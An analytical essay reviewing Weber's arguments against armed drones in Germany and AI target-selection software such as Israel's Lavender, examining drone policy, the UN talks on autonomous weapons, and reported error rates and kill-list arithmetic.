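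The German military then leased five Heron TP drones from Israel. Die Linke (2020), Germany's Left party, complained that they came with built-in mounts for bombs and missiles, at an extra cost of 50 million euros. In May 2020 the defence ministry (Bundesministerium der Verteidigung, 2020) invited experts, civil society and all parliamentary groups to a panel to open a public debate. Die Linke called the debate a pretence, but although the drones had mounts, the decision to buy missiles for them was still open.

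In her interview with Universität Paderborn during this debate, Weber said that the defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, kept invoking the protection of soldiers without explaining it. Weber argued that drones are weapons of attack and cannot ward off an attack early. Their pilots normally follow a target for weeks or months before they kill.

That describes American targeted killings better than the situation that worried German soldiers. If a patrol in Mali drives into an ambush, the crew of an unarmed drone can film it and call for help. The crew of an armed drone can also fire within minutes, so a weapon of attack can protect people, as artillery does.

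Weber argues more convincingly that the army could protect its reconnaissance missions by other means. In a report that the campaign group Attac publicised, two US veterans proposed firing the missiles from a launcher on the ground while an unarmed drone marks the target. They thought this would protect troops more effectively, without the hatred that an armed drone provokes by hovering overhead for days. It could work well near a base, but a patrol far out in the desert would have to bring the launcher along.

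### Does a drone make war easier to start?

Weber also argues that drones lower the threshold for war, because politicians hope to pursue their interests without endangering their own troops. Her example is Barack Obama, who held that the 2011 intervention in Libya did not need congressional approval because a war without ground troops was not a "real" war. But crewed jets flew most of that campaign, so the example shows how a president can get around a parliament by using air power in general, which Germany already had without armed drones.

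Germany also has a stricter rule, which requires the Bundestag to approve armed missions abroad. In the same volume that reprinted Weber's essay, the American political scientist Peter W. Singer asked whether governments would still need parliament's consent if they sent no soldiers to the battlefield. The Bundestag would presumably insist on a vote, but it might approve a mission more readily if no German soldiers could be killed.

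Rudolf (2014), in *Töten durch Drohnen*, discusses both the fear that drones lower the threshold for using force and the hope that they could make justified missions easier, such as humanitarian ones that might otherwise never happen. Whether a lower threshold is bad therefore depends on which wars a government would start, and Weber expects the wrong ones. She asks whether Germans want to help establish a Western "world police", and points out that the wars in Afghanistan and Yemen neither succeeded nor spared soldiers and civilians. Their record gives reasonable grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show that either war would have been shorter or less likely without drones.

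### The people underneath and the people at the screen

Weber has better evidence that drones frighten civilians. Drones can circle an area day and night, while a fighter-bomber stays for only an hour or two. Her 2011 essay cites the Canadian correspondent Graeme Smith, who described villagers in Waziristan, in north-western Pakistan, taking sedatives at night and antidepressants in the morning, and sweeping their rooms and yards for microchips every few hours. A psychiatrist in Peshawar told Smith that headaches, insomnia and anxiety were increasing rapidly. In the interview, Weber added that studies from Pakistan show that parents are keeping their children home from school and that trade has largely stopped.

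All this evidence comes from places where the CIA was hunting people, and a German drone guarding a convoy would presumably do less harm. Weber said she didn't want to impute anything to the German ministry, but that American practice also shapes what soldiers and politicians expect. One could also reply more simply on her behalf that a villager who hears a drone cannot tell whose it is or what rules its crew follows. The drone's ability to stay in the air for a long time, which makes it useful to a patrol, also keeps the villager awake.

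Weber raises the trauma of drone pilots partly to challenge the minister's own argument. She says the minister should explain how the aim of protecting soldiers fits with post-traumatic stress among the pilots. They see the effects of their shots far more clearly than combat jet pilots do, and may have to watch a person slowly bleed to death. Weber says such disorders are frequent and recommends the documentary *National Bird*, but she gives no rate and no comparison with soldiers on the ground, who can suffer the same disorders and also risk being shot. The diagnosis is also uncertain. In *Ethik und Militär* (2014), a journal on military ethics, Michael Matthews asked whether drone pilots suffer from post-traumatic stress, an existential crisis or "moral injury", distress at having violated one's own conscience.

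The trauma argument is also hard to reconcile with her earlier essay, in which she quoted the UN rapporteur Philip Alston on the "PlayStation mentality" of drone killing. Pilots who feel they are playing a game should not be traumatised by it. Weber answered in 2020 that killing without risk brings out unethical behaviour in some people, as she thinks it did with the English longbow, while the close-up video distresses others.

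### From piloted drones to swarms

Her last argument is about where the technology leads. Her example was the September 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, which she thought Houthi rebels from Yemen had probably carried out. The Houthis claimed the attack, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement. If the rebels overwhelmed Saudi air defences by themselves, many armed groups could carry out similar attacks. The example is weaker support for that conclusion if Iran, a state with a missile industry, used its own missiles.

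A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the attack, since people had preset the targets either way. A Heron TP, a large aircraft with a crew on the ground, also has little in common with a one-way drone. A government could just as well see the attack as a reason to buy better air defences.

Germany's refusal to arm its drones might not have slowed the trend much either. Koch and Schörnig (2017) argue that civilian technology, rather than arms companies' laboratories, drives military robotics.

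In the interview, Weber called for a ban on "these technologies" just after mentioning "(semi-)autonomous" swarms, so it isn't entirely clear how much she wanted to prohibit. She went on to say that possessing and using such weapons is never innocent, and that a simple weighing of pros and cons therefore makes no sense to her. This is strange, because she also argues against armed drones by citing their consequences, such as frightened children and traumatised pilots, and that kind of argument has to count benefits such as a rescued patrol as well.

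### What Germany decided

Just before Christmas 2020, the Social Democrats, the junior partner in the governing coalition, blocked the arming of the five Heron TPs. "We are negligently putting soldiers' lives at risk", a furious Kramp-Karrenbauer said, according to European Business Review. The following April, lawmakers insisted that the planned Eurodrone also stay unarmed for the time being, according to SDQuebec's *German defense minister vows to keep fighting for armed drones* (2021). In June 2021, Weber spoke in Berlin at a hearing on a proposed new human right concerning drones. Universität Paderborn announced the hearing as part of an "Airspace Tribunal".

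The Social Democrats changed course within a year. Their coalition agreement with the Greens and the Free Democrats included a pledge to acquire armed drones, and the new defence minister, Christine Lambrecht, was a Social Democrat. Ednews quotes her as saying that it must always be "the human being who decides, not a computer". If that was guaranteed, she said, armed drones could help protect soldiers. In April 2022 the responsible Bundestag committees approved weapons for the Heron TP.

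Russia had invaded Ukraine six weeks earlier, but the coalition had made its pledge before the invasion. The war therefore cannot explain the change of course, though it probably made the decision easier to defend. *#DrohnenDebatte2022* (2023), an analysis from the German Aerospace Center, treats people's sense of security as a driver of the ethical debate.

Lambrecht's condition that a person, not a machine, decides on every shot matches what a treaty on autonomous weapons would require. It addresses only Weber's worry about swarms. Piloted drones can still frighten the people living below them, their pilots can still suffer from what the camera shows, and parliament can still approve their use in a war too easily. Weber's opposition therefore goes further than the treaty, which would leave Germany's piloted drones legal even if the effort at the UN succeeded completely.

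### Ukraine and the human decision

The war in Ukraine supports Weber's argument about swarms better than the Saudi attack did. Both armies jam the radio links that remotely steered drones depend on, and an obvious remedy is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. In *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*, a 2024 policy paper from two German peace organisations, Çetin and Menninger cite Ukraine's Saker Scout, which can find, identify and attack targets even where communications are blocked.

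They also describe loitering munitions, which search an area for a target, fly into it and explode. Many of these still need a person's approval before they strike, but Çetin and Menninger warn that someone could remove that step. In another mode, the munition strikes unless a person vetoes it. Lambrecht's condition restricted the army little with a Heron TP over Mali, but it is more restrictive with a munition that loses contact just before it reaches a tank, because the army must then either give up the shot or let the software take it.

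In 2025 the German military began trials of loitering munitions from Helsing and another start-up, Stark. In its diplomacy, Germany has favored regulating autonomous weapons but has not led the push for it. It voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in December 2023. In 2024 Germany and Namibia led the negotiations on the UN's Pact for the Future, but Çetin and Menninger note that other states weakened the call for a binding instrument. Germany was not among the seven states that proposed a binding protocol in November 2026, although a state can support a proposal without sponsoring it.

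In her December 2025 essay for IMI, Weber looks beyond drones to European rearmament as a whole. She sees it as a response to the West's fear of losing its dominance, and connects it with authoritarian politics and a backlash against gender equality. In her view, talk of an imminent Russian attack serves to justify rapidly growing military budgets, while education, work, health care and less poverty actually secure peace.

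Weber's case now depends largely on whether she is right about Russia. In 2020 she was arguing against distant interventions that Germany could decline to join. A country under attack has no such choice, so if an attack on a NATO member is a serious possibility, the question about the threshold for using force matters much less. Weber explains why politicians might want to exaggerate the danger, but governments can also exploit a real threat, and she doesn't examine Russia's forces or intentions.

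Weber writes that Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan serve as laboratories for AI-supported weapons, and that the weekly software updates to Helsing's drones are part of this. But the three wars differ in who agreed to the experiment. Ukraine's government chose to use these drones against an invader, and an army can hardly wait a year for a fix when a new kind of jamming makes its drones fail. Civilians in Gaza had no say in what the Israeli military tried out on them. Ukrainian conscripts and villagers near the front did not individually agree either, though many of them might prefer a drone with week-old software to no drone.

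## Extending the demand for a ban to target-selection software

In Weber's view, the long argument over autonomous weapons drew attention away from software that picks out people for soldiers to kill. In *Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt* ("A carefully constructed machine of violence"), an article for the German journal PROKLA, Weber (2024) partly blamed governments. The major powers quarrelled over the definition of an autonomous weapon, probably to escape regulation, while others dismissed such weapons as "Terminator" fantasies. Then the war in Gaza showed how much armies already relied on software to find targets. In April, Fortune (2024) similarly noted that much of the coverage of experts' warnings had focused on Terminator-style weapons.

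Weber had been writing about kill lists for years, and she says the reports from Gaza gave her déjà vu. She also noticed a change in how armies talk about AI. Critics had described it as a technology that people might fail to control, but the Israeli military now presented it as an aid to lawful warfare, with a human in the loop to check each target.

### From the Disposition Matrix to Lavender

Weber sees the Disposition Matrix as a forerunner of target-selection software. In this database, Barack Obama's government merged the separate kill lists of the CIA and the US military. It matched the names of suspects with the drones or special forces needed to kill or capture them. Donald Trump abolished it and Joe Biden brought back a modified version.

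According to Weber, the matrix drew on the FBI's Terrorist Screening Database, which now lists about two million people. Tens of thousands have complained about being on it, and she reports that 98 percent of them were false positives whose names merely resembled someone else's. This is alarming, but it doesn't give the error rate of the whole list, because people who are wrongly listed are more likely to complain. Confusing two similar names is also a simpler mistake than misreading someone's behaviour.

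Most of what outsiders know about the Israeli system comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham with the Hebrew news site Local Call. His main sources are six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said that Lavender rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The software learns the characteristics of known members and then looks for those characteristics in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests that these might include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often.

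Officers choose the rating above which a person becomes a potential target. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerts them when that person enters the family home. A third, The Gospel, proposes buildings as targets. Weber reports that on some days it produced 50 targets, as many as human analysts had previously found in a year.

Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the probable method as "positive unlabeled learning". The training data contain some people whom the military has labelled as militants and many more with no label. The algorithm finds what the labelled people have in common and searches for those traits among the rest. Human Rights Watch thinks the process relies heavily on guesswork because most of the data are unconfirmed.

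The Israeli military denies nearly all of this. In its reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said that it uses no AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that analysts must examine every target independently. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", though the presentation doesn't show how the army used the tool after October 2023. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the army used these programs, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, concedes that nobody can fully check the reports without access to the systems.

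Weber finds the denial hard to believe because the data company Palantir had announced that it would work with the IDF. This is a weak reason, since a contract with Palantir is not evidence about Lavender. Her better reply is that even a simple database needs a rule for who goes into it.

### How the list grows

In her account of that rule, intelligence services collect phone records, emails, video, locations and social media posts, and software links people who are in contact with one another. The more often people communicate with a suspect, the more suspicion they attract, even if the contact is only a godfather, as she wrote in her 2025 essay for IMI. Searches for the Disposition Matrix often followed such links over two or three steps. Analysts use broad criteria because nobody can define a terrorist precisely enough to search for one and because they are afraid of missing someone dangerous.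 As a result, more people enter the database, and their contacts come under suspicion too.

Suppose, for illustration, that one suspect has 50 contacts and each of them has 50 more. Up to 2,500 people are then two steps from the suspect, and up to 125,000 are three steps away. The real numbers would be lower because relatives and neighbours share many of the same contacts. Still, a handful of suspects could connect an investigator to much of Gaza's population.

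The same arithmetic shows that contacts cannot be the whole explanation. Fifteen suspects with no contacts in common would lead to 37,500 people at two steps, slightly more than the 37,000 whom Lavender reportedly marked at its peak. Israel knew of far more than fifteen militants, so the software must have left out most people within two steps of a known militant. Weber only presumes, by analogy with the American lists, that Lavender uses link analysis.

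Abraham's sources give firmer support for her point about vague criteria. One, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the term "Hamas operative" was used loosely, so the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. This made the software more likely to mark other people who communicate as civilians do. A senior officer, "B.", said that the number of targets depended on where the army set the cut-off, and that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. also described superiors shouting for more targets, a different pressure from the fear of missing suspects that Weber emphasises.

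### What 10 percent means

The officers said that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people it marked as militants were not militants.

That is an estimate of people wrongly marked, and nobody knows how many of them the army killed. The rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred targets. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be roughly 7 to 13 percent, or about 2,500 to 5,000 people. The list was also presumably longest when the threshold was low, and a lower threshold normally lets in more mistakes, so the error rate for the full 37,000 may be higher than 10 percent. It is also unclear what counted as a correct identification. According to +972, the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than fighting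 for it.

The error rate is also very different when calculated as a share of civilians. With 2.3 million people in Gaza, 3,700 mistakes would mean that the software wrongly marked about one civilian in 600. It could classify more than 99 percent of civilians correctly and still put thousands of others on a kill list.

Many civilians would have died even if the software had identified every target correctly. Two of the officers said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and usually bombed these men at home. As another illustration, if 100 such strikes each killed the targeted man and five relatives, and ten of the men were civilians, 510 civilians would die. Flawless software would prevent ten of the strikes and save 60 civilians, but the other 450 would still die. The IDF says it assesses the expected harm to civilians for each target individually and does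 not strike when that harm would be excessive.

In her 2025 essay, Weber writes that Lavender identified 47,000 Palestinians as terrorists, but the article she cites for the system gives 37,000, as she did in 2024. She may have made a slip, or she may have had another list in mind. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an investigation from August 2025, describes an intelligence database with 47,653 names of suspected militants. Its sources said that the names came from the armed groups' own documents, so the database is not Lavender's output.

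She also states, without a source, that 83 percent of the dead were women and children. The August investigation gives 83 percent as the minimum share of civilians, including men. The reporters compared the 8,900 militants whom the army listed in May 2025 as certainly or probably dead with a total death toll of 53,000. The army did not dispute the findings at first, but three weeks later it called the figures incorrect. The calculation covers everyone killed in the war by any means, so it cannot show how many died because software had selected them.

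### Is the error built in?

Weber argues that error is "a built-in mechanism" of what the makers of these systems call optimisation, rather than a sign of immature technology. In her account, the systems search for dangers that nobody can define in advance. They try out correlations without a theory of causes, and each failure supplies data for the next attempt.

Relying on correlation is not such a serious flaw in itself, since a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it. But a correlation can stop holding when conditions change, and they change quickly in a war. One of Abraham's sources pointed out that Palestinians under bombardment change phones all the time, lose them, or give them to a friend or a wife. If frequent changes of phone raise a person's rating, as the commander's book suggests, fleeing an attack can make a civilian look more like a militant. Weber doesn't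 use this example, though it supports her argument better than most of those she does use.

She is also right that better software cannot settle who counts as a "Hamas operative". An officer critical of Lavender asked whether the term covers someone who helps the organisation without a salary, or who left it years ago. Programmers can make a machine apply a definition consistently, but people have to choose the definition, and the law of war limits which definitions can justify an attack.

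The error rate doesn't have to stay near 10 percent. The army could have removed civil defence workers from the training data, required a higher rating, or had an analyst read the evidence behind each name. According to the RUSI commentary, AI could make targeting more accurate, but Israel seems to have used it more for speed. If so, much of the error came from decisions that commanders could have made differently.

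Weber also relies on a 2006 warning by the security expert Bruce Schneier that data mining for terrorist plots will always be imprecise. That warning applies better to a worldwide watch list than to Lavender, because plots are extremely rare, whereas the armed groups in Gaza had tens of thousands of members. If Gaza had contained only 370 militants and the software had found them all, the same 3,700 false alarms would have meant ten wrong names for every right one. With 33,300 correct names, the false alarms make up a tenth of the list.

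Whether 10 percent is bad also depends on how often people get it wrong, and Abraham's officers gave no figure for that. A fair test would have analysts and software judge the same people by the same definition. Someone who didn't know either verdict would then check both against separate evidence, counting the militants each had missed as well as the civilians each had marked. B. trusted the "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His distrust of soldiers has some basis. According to the August 2025 investigation, a battalion in Rafah killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, although one of its officers said that all but two had been unarmed.

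But comparing percentages would leave out scale. Before this war, Israeli intelligence had a few dozen senior operatives on its list and built a case against each. If those analysts were wrong 20 percent of the time, twice as often as Lavender, but could handle only 50 names, they would make 10 mistakes, compared with the software's 3,700. Weber argues that such systems speed up killing and destruction as well as the search for targets, and this objection would apply even if the software were more accurate than any human.

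### What the German groups asked for

Near the end of her PROKLA article, Weber says it is right and important to demand that systems like Lavender be outlawed. She cites Berliner Gazette's *The Myth of ‘Targeted Killing’*, the English version of a statement by three German groups: the Working Group Against Armed Drones, IMI, and FIfF, an association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility. The German original, FIfF's *Targeted ? Killing*, is dated 29 April 2024.

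The groups' demand differed slightly from the one Weber endorsed. They wanted states to outlaw, as a war crime, targeted killing supported by systems such as Lavender. Under their proposal, an army could still use the software to warn a convoy of an ambush, but would commit a crime by using it to choose people for assassination.

Weber's shorter wording, a ban on the systems themselves, would be harder to put into a treaty. The IDF already says that Lavender is only a database, and a drafter would struggle to distinguish it from the databases that every intelligence service keeps. Such a ban might also cover the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product for reconnaissance, decision-making and targeting that NATO acquired in 2025. The groups' version avoids these problems but leaves a gap. The Gospel proposes buildings as targets, so an army could say that it was bombing a building rather than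 hunting a person.

There is no evidence that Weber signed the statement. The German text names no individuals, and FIfF-Kommunikation (2024), the association's journal, credits only the three groups. The English version lists four representatives: Susanne Grabenhorst, Christian Heck, Christoph Marischka and Rainer Rehak. Marischka presented a paper on AI and the war in Gaza at Weber's Paderborn conference that May, according to IMI (2024). Weber endorsed the statement seven months later, in her own article.

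### Software that only recommends

The UN talks would not produce the ban Weber wants, since the experts' draft covers only weapons that attack without human intervention. With Lavender, an officer approves the name and a pilot drops the bomb. If an army connected Lavender's list to drones that attacked without further approval, the draft would cover the combination. But an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that the target is a man, as B. said he did, is enough to keep the system outside the draft's definition, at least formally. The draft's requirement of human judgement and control would then not apply, because it is limited to weapons that meet the definition. A treaty might even encourage armies to keep a hurried officer in place, since removing him would bring the system under the new rules.

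The subject has come up alongside the talks. The programme for the experts' final session in 2026, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, included a lunchtime event on human control and "Military AI Beyond Weapons". Weber leaves open whether and how meaningful human control could apply to such software.

The existing law of war covers the attacks regardless of the tool used to plan them. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch stresses that the law presumes a person to be a civilian, and argues that assigning suspicion scores to a whole population reverses this presumption. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) cites warnings that officers fall into a routine when using such systems and that responsibility for violations weakens.

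The law regulates the software much less before an attack. It sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require an army to disclose the threshold it used. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare, and targeting software might count as one. However, Israel has not joined the protocol, and members may keep their reviews secret.
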